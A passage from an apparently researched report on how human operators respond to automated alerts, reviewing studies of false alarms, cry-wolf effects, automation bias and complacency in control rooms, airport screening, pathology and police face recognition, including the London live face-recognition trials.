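where C is the cost of acting on a false alert and L is the loss from ignoring a true one. If the two are equally bad, the operator should ignore any alert that is more likely false than true. If a missed event is 99 times worse, the operator should act on any alert with more than a 1% chance of being true. Bliss and colleagues' all-or-none students may have been following a rule of this sort, since they ignored every alarm when 25% were true and answered every alarm when 75% were.

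When only one alert in 1,050 is true, sending a team to every alert makes sense only if a missed event is over 1,000 times worse than a wasted trip. Checking an alert first takes much less effort, so an operator who stops looking at these alerts is probably making a mistake from the service's point of view, but one who looks and decides not to send anyone may be right.

People also learn to ignore particular types of alert. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a submarine's cybersecurity display, which lists signs of an intrusion alongside out-of-date printer software. The crew cannot fix some of the faults at sea, and some alerts never clear because they come from the way the system was installed. Ignoring those alerts is sensible, but it becomes a problem if the crew stops paying attention to the whole display. Similarly,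 a camera in a closed corridor may trigger an alert every night when the cleaner arrives. An operator who assumes the alert is for the cleaner will almost always be right, but may also dismiss the one alert caused by someone else.

Finally, operators may leave alerts unanswered because there are too many, even if they believe every one. Conklin and colleagues cite a survey by the security company Vectra AI in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, about three a minute, and could not deal with 67% of them. Vectra AI sells products that reduce alerts, so its figures deserve some caution. Conklin and colleagues also cite hospital research that counted up to 350 alarms per intensive-care bed per day.

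Field reports of "alert fatigue" rarely separate the effect of alert volume from the effect of false alerts, because systems that send many alerts also tend to send mostly false ones. In the same survey, teams classed 83% of alerts as false positives. But a system that sends few alerts can also send mostly false ones. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West African upper airspace, of which experts judged 313 to be false. That is less than one alert a day, so if those controllers came to ignore the system, the number of alerts would not be the reason.

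A service could find out why its operators ignore alerts by separately changing the number of alerts and the share that are true. If it halves the number but keeps the share the same, operators worn down by volume should respond to a larger proportion, while those who match their response rate to the share of true alerts should not change. If it raises the share from 20% to 40%, these matchers should respond about twice as often. Operators who weigh the consequences of responding against those of ignoring an alert may not change until the share is high enough to make responding worthwhile, and then respond to every alert.

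### When people can check

Most camera operators can check an alarm, unlike the students in the probability-matching experiments who had no way to do so. Manzey and colleagues tested how much this matters in four experiments with 256 participants, in which the share of true alarms ranged from 10% to 90%. In the first, participants could not check alarms, and most ignored many of them when half or fewer were true. In the second, participants could check the underlying data, though this took time from another task, and this cry-wolf effect became much smaller. Making checking more effortful in the third experiment made little difference, but adding another task in the fourth changed how people responded.

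This is encouraging for alerts about closed areas or abandoned bags, which an operator can usually check on the screen. It is less encouraging for warnings that a crowd may become dangerous, because the picture may not show whether the warning is right. The importance of other tasks is also a concern for control rooms like the one at Quebec City's airport, where operators answer calls and write reports between alerts. Even with the least accurate system in these experiments, one in ten alarms was true, about 100 times the share in the camera example.

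Air traffic control provides the best evidence from real work that false alarms need not produce a cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore true alarms. Controllers' software raises a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records around 497 such alerts at five centres, of which 47% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond late to them, and aircraft there did not lose safe separation more often.

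Air traffic controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. They were already following the aircraft and had their own idea of where each was going, so they could immediately check an alert against what they knew. About half of the alerts were true, and missing one could lead to a collision. A camera operator who opens an image of a station entrance for the first time that day has none of this background, and a much smaller share of the alerts will be true.

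Five centres are not many for a comparison of this kind, and they may have differed in other ways. Response counts from air traffic control are also easy to misread. In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, controllers did not respond to most alerts, but many of the alerts were very brief, and a controller may have already dealt with the conflict or seen that there was none. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, used the length of alerts and the timing of responses to estimate that 62% of conflict alerts during the cruise phase were nuisances, as were 91% of low-altitude warnings. To show a cry-wolf effect, researchers have to find slower or rarer responses to true alerts, as Wickens and colleagues tried to do, because a low overall response rate could mean that controllers were judging correctly.

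### Differences between operators

Average response rates can hide large differences between people. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 university students steer a simulated surveillance drone while looking for human figures in sets of four photographs. An automated aid announced "danger" or "safe". Its danger alerts were correct 70% of the time and its safe messages 84% of the time, but the researchers did not tell the students how accurate it was. Students could see only one task at a time, so they had to leave the steering task to check the photographs, and each switch took half a second.

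Over 100 trials, the share of alerts that students followed without checking rose from 29% to 54%. Hardly any individual student showed probability matching, although the group average seemed to be moving towards the 70% of alerts that were true, as probability matching would predict. By the last quarter of the experiment, 16 students followed more than 90% of alerts without checking, 15 followed fewer than 10%, and only ten were in between. More students had come to trust safe messages than alerts, with 20 almost always accepting a safe message without checking and six almost never doing so.

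The 15 students who rarely followed an alert blindly may have checked the photographs first rather than ignored the alert. This measure can't distinguish checking every alert from dismissing every alert, a difference that is vital in a control room. The experiment does show that people with the same aid and the same experience can settle into opposite habits within about 20 minutes. How an alert is handled may therefore depend on who is on shift. A service that logs which operator handled each alert, as SNCF did, could look for such differences, which would be hidden if it published only an average.

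Students who stopped checking alerts had some reason to. Scores for finding threats stayed about the same through the experiment, while steering scores rose by almost 30%. Because 70% of the alerts were true, accepting them without checking did the students little harm. An operator who did the same where nearly every alert is false would constantly send out patrols.

### Explosives alarms at airports

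Most of the evidence so far comes from students. Airport security screeners' work is closer to a camera operator's, and some screeners get automated alarms from software that draws a red frame around any part of an X-ray image that may contain explosives. Since the X-ray experiment with 122 screeners, the same Swiss researchers have run two more studies with professionals.

The first, *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022), tested 100 screeners and analysed results from 98. The screeners looked for bombs, guns and knives inside laptops and other electrical goods. One group saw the devices in trays and had no alarms. A second group also saw them in trays but had alarms. A third had alarms and saw the devices packed inside bags, which made the images much harder to read. Each screener had up to 15 seconds for each of 384 images.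 The software marked 12 of the 16 bombs and raised 34 false alarms, so 26% of its alarms were true. Screeners knew its error rates and had practised with it.

| | Devices in trays | Devices inside bags |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms that screeners ignored | 42% | 54% |
| False alarms that screeners accepted | 13% | 8% |
| Bombs without an alarm that screeners missed | 60% | 82% |

Together, these rates mean that screeners with alarms found about 54% of the bombs in trays and 39% of those in bags, while the software alone marked 75%. Alarms helped screeners find more bombs in trays than the group without them did, but the airport would have found even more by treating every alarm as true. The human check missed some bombs that the software had marked, but it also removed most false alarms.

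Huegli and colleagues describe the ignored alarms as a strong cry-wolf effect. That can be only part of the explanation, because the two groups had the same number of false alarms but screeners ignored more true ones when the devices were in bags. Screeners also accepted far more true alarms than false ones, so they were not dismissing alarms indiscriminately. Applying the formula for d′ to the averages gives about 1.3 for both groups. By this rough measure, screeners were equally good at telling true alarms from false ones, but wanted stronger evidence when the image was cluttered. They treated not seeing a bomb as a reason to overrule the alarm, even though someone had hidden the bomb to keep it from being seen.

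The researchers also conclude that screeners relied too heavily on the absence of an alert, which would be an example of automation bias. This is harder to establish. Screeners may miss a bomb because the lack of an alert reassured them or because the bomb was very hard to see. Separating these explanations would require knowing how often screeners miss the same bombs without the software, and no group searched bags without it.

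Screeners' stated trust in the software was not significantly related to their compliance or reliance. A questionnaire may therefore not reveal whether operators ignore alerts, so a service that wants to know should observe how they respond.

The study recommends taking the decision away from the screener and having staff open the bag or test it for traces of explosives whenever the software raises an alarm. If that check found every bomb and screeners went on searching the remaining images as before, the airport would find 85% of bombs in trays and about 80% of those in bags. Staff would also have to check the roughly 9% of harmless items that set off an alarm. For a camera alert, the nearest equivalent to opening the bag is sending someone to look, which costs more and can put people in danger if the alert is for a suspected gun.

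### Alarms that point to the wrong place

An alarm can also cause a miss elsewhere in the same image. The second study, *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), tested 112 screeners and analysed results from 99. The software again searched only for explosives and marked 48 of 64 bombs. It also raised 32 wrong alarms. One group saw all of these on harmless bags, another saw them all on bags that contained a gun or a knife but with the red frame around something else, and a third saw 16 of each.

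Screeners missed more knives when some of the alarm frames marked the wrong part of the image, and the difference between groups was about eight percentage points. Only half of the knife images in the second group, and a quarter in the third, had a misplaced frame, so the difference for those images may have been larger. The effect was weaker and less consistent for guns, which are easier to recognise. The screeners knew such errors could happen and recognised many of the misplaced frames, yet some still overlooked the knife. The researchers suggest that people may stop searching once they have dealt with the marked area.

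The same thing could happen in a control room. An operator might open an alert about an abandoned bag, see its owner standing next to it and close the image without noticing a fight at the other end of the platform. The log would record a false alarm that the operator had handled correctly. SNCF's preference for alerts without an outline may help prevent this, but every alarm the screeners saw had one, so the study didn't test this.

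Screeners in this study found 90% to 93% of bombs, including most of those that the software missed. These bombs were not inside electrical goods, so screeners could recognise the wires, detonator and power source. The software had a 75% hit rate in both studies, but screeners using it found far more bombs than it did in one study and far fewer in the other. Other conditions also differed, as 60% of alarms were true in the second study, compared with 26% in the first, and bombs were almost three times as common. Still, the contrast suggests that people improve on a detector mainly when they can see the evidence for themselves.

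Prohibited items were more common in both studies than at real airport checkpoints, which made the work easier. They appeared in 12.5% of images in the first study and 24% in the second, compared with about 2% to 4% at checkpoints, even counting the artificial threats that airports add to keep screeners alert. Because people miss more targets when targets are rare, the researchers expect misplaced alarms to do more harm in real work.

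### Subway baggage

In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) simulated bag checks at a subway entrance, where screeners have to work fast, with 18 graduate students at Tsinghua University. Six students used each of three versions of the software, which classified 70%, 80% or 90% of bags correctly. With a simple danger-or-safe message, people and software together always did better than the software alone, but the advantage in d′ shrank from about 70% with the worst version to 11% with the best. This fits Meyer and Kuchar's calculation that a person adds little to a much better detector. With graded messages that also expressed uncertainty, students using the best version did worse than the software alone.

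In interviews, students with the 70% version said they felt they had to check every bag the software had called safe, while those with the 90% version were happy to follow its advice. Their reliance changed in the direction Meyer's theory predicts. However, Zhou had told them in advance how accurate the software was, which camera operators may never learn.

With six people in each group, one or two unusual students could have changed the results considerably. Zhou also excluded a participant whose accuracy was lower than the software's, reasoning that he had probably misunderstood the instructions or not followed them. He may have, but the screeners in the first airport study were trained professionals who understood their task, and they also found fewer bombs than their software marked.

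## Automation bias and complacency

Psychologists often blame automation bias or complacency when people repeat a machine's mistakes or overlook what it missed. Automation bias means relying on an automated cue instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It can lead to commission errors, in which someone acts on a wrong alert despite available evidence against it, and omission errors, in which someone fails to notice an event because no alert came. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants.

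One operator could make a commission error, make an omission error and be complacent in a single evening. At eight o'clock, the operator makes a commission error by sending a team to an abandoned bag after reading only the alert message, although the picture shows a woman holding the bag's strap. At nine, the operator makes an omission error. Someone climbs down onto the track and the software raises no alert. The operator has that platform on a screen and would once have checked it regularly, but now notices nothing until a train driver calls. Between ten and eleven, the operator doesn't look at the platforms at all, despite knowing that the software misses one intruder in four. Nothing happens in that hour, so there is no error, but the operator has been complacent if the risk justified a look.

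Operators make a commission error when they comply with a false alert, and an omission error when they rely on the system to flag an event and miss it because no alert came. Complacency is a habit of checking the system too little, and it can last for months without causing either error.

### When following a wrong alert is reasonable

A wasted trip does not prove that the operator made a commission error, because the alert may have been the best evidence available. Suppose half of all alerts about people in a tunnel are true, but the camera picture is dark. An operator who checks the picture sees nobody in 90% of cases when the tunnel is empty and in 60% of cases when someone is there. After seeing nobody, the operator should still put the chance that someone is there at 40% (0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9)). If leaving someone in the tunnel is ten times worse than a wasted trip, it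 is right to send a team whenever that chance is above 9%. Sending a team is therefore a sound decision here, even if the tunnel turns out to be empty and the operator seems to have trusted the software over their own eyes.

With good lighting, the operator might overlook a person only 1% of the time. If the operator looked and saw no one, the chance that someone was there would fall to about 1%, and sending a team would be a mistake.

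*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), a philosophical analysis, limits automation bias to cases where accessible evidence contradicts the system's output. Evidence is accessible if someone with the right expertise could recognise the contradiction without unreasonable effort. An operator who gets five alerts a minute and has time to check two may pass on some false ones, but under this definition the cause is overload, not bias.

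### Measuring commission and omission errors

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing the same task with and without an automated aid. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had a computer that announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers warned this group that the computer could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were. Of 100 events, the computer failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

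*Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) reports the error rates, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the scores for all the events.

| Events | With the computer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 that the computer failed to announce | 41% missed | 3% missed |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 65% of instructions followed | n/a |
| 88 that the computer handled correctly | 94% correct responses | 82% correct responses |
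| All 100 | 89% correct responses | 84% correct responses |

Students without the computer hardly ever missed the six unannounced events, so the events were easy to see, and the other group missed so many because they had the computer. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all of them.

In the 1999 paper, students with the computer responded correctly to five more of the 100 events than students without it. The paper's summary says the students without it did better, which is true of the events the computer got wrong. Students with the computer responded correctly to 11 more of the 88 events that it handled correctly, but they also had about two extra misses and four wrong actions. If their behaviour stayed the same, the computer would stop being useful once it was wrong about 20% of the time.

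The students underrated the computer, guessing on average that 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility followed more of the wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66), and those who thought it gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (−0.44). These correlations come from 39 people who answered the questions after their flights, so their own mistakes may have influenced their answers.

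Professionals make commission errors too. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they could have checked five other signs of fire. Yet the same pilots said afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were also likely to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. An operator may therefore be honest but wrong about why they believed an alert, and a recording of the screen is better evidence.

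### How much checking is enough?

Skitka and colleagues attributed much of automation bias to people's tendency to save effort. People take the easiest route to a decision, and they work less hard when they share a task, even with a computer. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the research on both problems and gave attention a larger role. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with an automated one for a person's attention. For example, an operator on the telephone may neglect a camera with detection software because the call needs constant attention and the camera seems not to. This inattention can lead to an omission error if the software misses something or a commission error if it raises a false alarm.

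According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Parasuraman and Manzey also saw overtrust as a cause, and found little evidence about what happens when people look at contradictory information and still follow the machine. These people may give the alert too much weight, or they may look at the picture without taking it in. Competing tasks cannot fully explain automation bias either, since Lyell and Coiera's review of medical research found it in people with only one task, such as looking for cancer on a scan.

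The psychologist Neville Moray objected to the idea of complacency. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes a complaint by Moray and Inagaki (2000) that calling operators complacent blames them for failing to detect signals. An operator who watches several things and checks each as often as they should will still sometimes be looking elsewhere when one fails. A missed event therefore doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, researchers have to work out the best rate of checking and show that the operator checked less often.

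For a camera, the calculation might go like this. Each look costs c, the software misses λ incidents per minute on that camera, and each minute of delay in finding one costs L. If an incident continues until the operator looks, and the operator looks every T minutes, the average delay is T/2. Looking then costs c/T per minute, and delay costs λLT/2. The total is lowest when

T = √(2c / (λL))

Suppose a ten-second look at a camera uses 8 cents of the operator's time, each minute of delay in noticing an incident costs $100, and the software misses one incident per camera every 100 hours. The operator should then look at each camera about every three minutes. If misses are 100 times rarer, looking every half-hour is enough, though that would be far too seldom at the original miss rate. With 100 cameras, looking at each one every three minutes would take more than five operators, so an operator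 working alone could fall far short of that rate without being complacent.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this kind of test to a flight simulation with one automated task. People using automation whose reliability was constant and high monitored it in a way that incurred greater penalties under the model, which suggests that complacency in Moray's strict sense can occur. In that model, however, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, unlike in the camera example. The standard for judging an operator depends heavily on the task and on the penalties the modeller includes.

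Unless a control room knows how often its software misses incidents, a manager who finds an unnoticed incident on a recording has no basis for calling the operator complacent. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) similarly object to the term "over-reliance", which they think misdescribes why people miss events when an alerting system is silent. The term leads organisations to favour training or new procedures, which address only some of the causes.

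### Deferring to the machine after looking

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. When an alert reports an unattended bag, an operator with weak automation bias doesn't look at the picture, while one with strong automation bias sees the owner holding the strap and sends a team anyway. A service would have to respond differently to each, since opening the picture automatically may help an operator who doesn't look but won't help one who looks and still defers to the alert.

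They regard weak automation bias as negligence, which can be a moral failing when lives are at stake. They argue that strong automation bias, which is deferring to a machine merely because it is a machine, interferes with people's ability to act on their own beliefs and conflicts with the duty to exercise human judgement in a high-stakes job. But they accept that deferring can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people at something people cannot verify.

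Jovchevski and colleagues argue that being unsure of one's own judgement does not justify deferring to a system, because justified trust depends on how good the system is. They imagine a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant creditworthy, then accepts the software's high-risk rating despite knowing that its data include too few people with irregular incomes. Deferring was a mistake because the officer had a specific reason to distrust the rating.

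The example is convincing, but it does not cover an operator who has no such reason and who guesses less accurately than the software when the picture is dark. That operator will be right more often by following the software. Neither a single bad result nor the fact that the operator looked first is evidence of bias.

An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) provides evidence of strong automation bias. Participants decided whether to cooperate with a stranger after seeing the stranger's past choices. Among those who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from AI encouraged it. Advice from a human expert had no significant effect. Those who followed the AI advice acted against a judgement they had already formed, although some may have believed that the AI knew something they didn't.

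### Experiments with AI advice

Researchers can measure deference by recording a person's answer before and after they get advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) did this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually got a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or switch. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, but about half of the recommendations were wrong.

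Kahn and colleagues compare the 2024 results to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge. People with a slight background in AI tended to defer too readily, and those who knew more did so less. People also switched more often when the adviser was said to be well tested.

The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When AI gave wrong advice about the easier aircraft, cadets switched to the wrong answer in about 8% of cases and the comparison group in about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, but the description made almost no difference to the comparison group.

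These rates understate how often wrong AI advice led people to abandon a correct answer, because the denominators include people whose first answer was already wrong. If participants' first answers were right as often as they had been during practice, wrong advice led the public to abandon roughly one in three correct answers and the cadets one in nine.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, though they say their experiment cannot prove this. Cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of aircraft in practice, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice from a supposedly well-tested system, so some of the public's switching was sensible. Practice scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice, which counts against skill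 as the explanation, but five practice aircraft are a crude measure of skill. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more common.

The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure seems to include trials in which people already agreed with the advice and had no reason to switch. Only about half of the trials had correct advice, so people would have had to reject nearly all of it to reach 45%. The figure therefore probably doesn't show that people ignore good advice far more often than they follow bad advice.

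In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, a routine part of their work. Over half had more than 15 years' experience. After a two-week break, the specialists repeated the task with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

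In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), an expert whose first estimate was on the correct side of the cutoff switched to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI system. In another 29, an expert switched from the wrong side to the correct one, also in agreement with the system. Overall, AI reduced the average error from about 14 percentage points to 12.

The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those in which the AI system was right and could not have misled anyone. When the AI system was wrong, it must have overturned a larger share of correct judgements. But no group repeated the task without AI, and people who estimate by eye sometimes give a different answer the second time, so ordinary variation may account for some of the 38 cases.

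Jovchevski and colleagues cite an earlier report of this experiment as an example of strong automation bias. This seems doubtful, because the experts had made their first estimates two weeks before and may have forgotten them. They may have let the AI system's figure influence a new estimate. On average, the second estimate was slightly closer to the expert's first one than to the AI system's (the weights were 0.55 and 0.44). Rosbach and colleagues note that an even split between two independent estimates would generally be rational. More worryingly, the experts also moved towards the AI system's figure when it was poor, although not as far.

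### What makes people follow or ignore alerts

**Time pressure.** The pathologists made half of their estimates against a ten-second countdown. With the countdown, the weight they gave to the AI system rose from 0.41 to 0.48. They abandoned a correct judgement 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but their average error in those cases was 28 percentage points with it and 19 without. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people depended more on automation under time pressure and another in which they depended on it less. In a control room, time is usually short because alerts pile up, and an operator may save time by either accepting or dismissing alerts without looking at them.

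Evidence is mixed on whether people defer more to automation when checking it takes more effort. In the alarm experiments by Manzey and colleagues, deference changed little when checking took more effort, but it did change when participants were given another task. People also fail to check when checking is fairly easy. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. Even in simple cases, wrong advice raised commission errors by 65.8%, partly because students looked at less of the information that could have shown the advice was wrong.

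**Experience.** Pathologists with over 15 years' experience depended less on AI than those with under five, by about 0.18 on a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it). Studies of other doctors suggest the same, although wrong advice misled radiologists at every level of experience. More experienced pilots, however, made more omission errors. Perhaps experience in judging evidence protects people from wrong advice, while long experience with reliable automation teaches them to stop checking. If so, an experienced operator could be better than a new one at rejecting false alerts but worse at noticing what the software missed.

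**Accountability.** Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may just have been more careful people. Accountability can also encourage deference to automation. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted the accuracy of software that predicts reoffending but preferred to use it because it reduced their professional risk. An operator has a similar incentive to defer if the log records who dismissed a true alert, while passing on a false one only sends someone else on an unnecessary trip.

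Adding a second operator may not reduce these errors much. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students did the flight task alone or in pairs, with both members of each pair responsible for monitoring. Pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as students working alone. The second student also had to solve arithmetic problems, which may have distracted them from monitoring, but control room staff also have other work to do.

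People often abandon an algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even when it does better than they do, a reaction known as algorithm aversion. But in research by Dzindolet and colleagues, telling people why an aid might make mistakes increased their trust in it, although they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's finding that constantly accurate automation led to more automation bias errors than automation whose accuracy varied.

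In the flight simulator, 94% of the computer's instructions were right, so the students had little practice at catching a wrong one. A control room operator who finds that only one alert in 1,050 is true gets constant practice, and is more likely to dismiss a true alert than to accept a false one without looking. Commission errors, such as accepting a false alert, are a greater danger where most alerts are true.

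Unlike camera operators, the students and online volunteers faced no consequences for a mistake, which may have made them careless. The pathologists' results show that long experience does not make people immune to automation bias, but the pathologists studied every image, whereas an operator with 100 cameras mostly sees those with alerts. Neither the aircraft experiments nor the pathology one measured omission errors, which may be the more serious problem in a control room because operators rarely learn of them.

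## Face-recognition alerts and the independence of the human check

Live face recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police are looking for. When two faces are similar enough, the software sends an alert with both images, and an officer decides whether colleagues in the street should stop the person. The argument for relying on this human check has four steps:

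1. The software proposes a match between a passer-by and someone on the watchlist.
2. A person compares the two faces before anyone acts.
3. The person's mistakes are unrelated to the software's.
4. The person therefore catches most false matches.

The first two steps are a procedure that any force can adopt, but the other two are claims about how people judge faces. Suppose people wrongly accept 20% of pairs of strangers as the same person. If their errors are independent of the software's, they will also accept 20% of false alerts. They will accept more if they tend to confuse the same faces as the software, or if seeing an alert makes them more likely to agree with it.

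### Faces that fool both

In a false alert, the software has picked two strangers from thousands of comparisons because their faces look alike. The officer therefore sees only pairs of strangers who are hard to tell apart.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, measured how accurately people check the software's matches. Australia's passport office uses face recognition to find applicants who already hold a passport under another name. The software searches existing passport photographs and shows staff the eight most similar faces. In the first experiment, 36 students each looked for the applicant in 300 of these lists, half of which included an older photograph of that person. They gave the right answer for 45% of adults and 39% of children. Always answering "not there" would have scored 50% but missed every applicant who was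 in the list.

The second experiment compared 48 untrained people with two groups of passport staff. The 24 officers who checked such lists in their daily work were right 48% of the time, the same as the untrained group. Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in detail when colleagues suspect fraud, were right 69% of the time. Years in the job made no difference in either staff group. Individual officers' scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

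In an earlier experiment with lists of ten photographs, people made errors only 30% of the time, but those photographs were taken minutes apart. In the passport study, adults had aged almost ten years between photographs, which makes a true match harder to see. People also often picked someone when the applicant was not on the list, which ageing does not explain. White and colleagues attribute those errors to the software, which had searched more than a million images for lookalikes.

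A police alert shows one candidate instead of eight, so these error rates don't apply to it directly. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) offers a closer comparison. Passport officers compared a photograph with the person in front of them, and they accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else.

*Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) also provides direct evidence that people and software tend to make mistakes on the same pairs of faces. It used a real algorithm's results on a face-matching test, and the pairs that were difficult for the algorithm were often difficult for people too. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) suggests that this is because people recognise faces themselves, perhaps using features similar to those the software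 uses, which they don't do with other common biometrics.

### When people see the software's answer

Howard and colleagues tested whether people judge two faces differently when they are shown an answer about whether the faces match. They gave 376 volunteers 12 pairs of faces, chosen to be difficult and printed on paper, and analysed the answers of 343. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and were told it came from either a computer or a human. Each pair carried the wrong label for half of these volunteers.

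| Label | Same person, judged "same" | Different people, judged "same" | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

If the label had distracted people from the faces, it would have lowered d′. If it had only made them more willing to say "same", it would have lowered the criterion, the similarity they required before answering "same", and left d′ unchanged.

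Volunteers could tell faces apart about equally well with either label, as the differences in d′ were within the margin of error. But their criterion clearly differed between the two labels, and they needed less similarity to say "same" when the label was also "same". Labels from a computer and from a human had almost identical effects, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than a computer's.

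Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, had found a similar effect and suggested that the labels drew attention away from the faces. Howard and colleagues' results count against that explanation. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people in Fysh and Bindemann's experiments followed the labels even when told to ignore them. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that labels had more influence when the faces were masked, which suggests that people rely on the software more when they can see less of a face.

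Meyer and Kuchar's ideal user is also more lenient after an alert, so this shift is not a mistake in itself. But every face-recognition alert carries the label "same", including the false ones, so the person checking becomes more lenient on the false alerts that the check is meant to catch.

### People and software as a team

Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, tested how often people correct a system that is usually right. They had 160 people judge 40 pairs of faces alone and another 40 with answers from a simulated system, which the participants knew was right 95% of the time. The system got two of those 40 pairs wrong, labelling one pair of strangers as the same person and one matching pair as different people.

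Participants were right 82% of the time alone and 91% of the time with the system's help, but they would have scored 95% by accepting all of its answers. On average, they corrected 1.1 of its two errors and overruled about 2.6 of its 38 correct answers. On the difficult pairs that the system got wrong, people were right 78% of the time without seeing its answer and about 56% of the time when they saw it.

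The participants who said they trusted the system gained more from its help, but they also corrected fewer of its errors. Fifteen of the 160 got every pair right with help, so some people can correct the system's errors as the argument for human checking requires. Those fifteen tended to be good at matching faces already.

To test whether people correct the software's obvious mistakes, Carragher and Hancock had their system fail only on pairs of faces that more than 89% of people judged correctly. Participants still often left the errors uncorrected. Because these pairs were easy for people, the result cannot be explained by people and software finding the same faces difficult, so the displayed answer must have influenced the participants.

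The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and each saw very few errors. Police officers might be more careful, but they also work faster and under more pressure. The best evidence about officers comes from trials in London.

### The London trials

The Metropolitan Police tested live face recognition at ten deployments between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray observed the last six, in Stratford, Soho and Romford, for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019). They watched officers judge alerts in the control room, which was usually in a van, and followed what happened in the street. The software produced 46 alerts, of which 42 could be analysed.

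| What happened | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 42 |
| Officers rejected the match | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person | 26 |
| Person disappeared into the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person | 22 |
| Identity check confirmed the match | 8 |
| Identity check showed the match was wrong | 14 |

Officers stopped 14 people because of a false match and eight because of a correct one. Nobody checked the identities of the 16 people whose matches officers rejected, or of the four people officers lost sight of. If all 16 rejected matches were false and all four lost people were correctly matched, officers rejected 16 of 30 false matches, or 53%. Any other assumption gives a lower figure. The volunteers whom Howard and colleagues showed a "same person" label rejected 75% of false matches, though they judged different faces and had as much time as they wanted.

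Officers became more critical of the alerts as the trials went on. They accepted the first seven analysed alerts, six of which were wrong, and then rejected 16 of the next 35. Experience with false alerts may have made them more cautious. But the watchlists had also grown from a few hundred people to around 2,000, and some of the later matches were easy to reject because the two people were of different sexes or ethnic groups.

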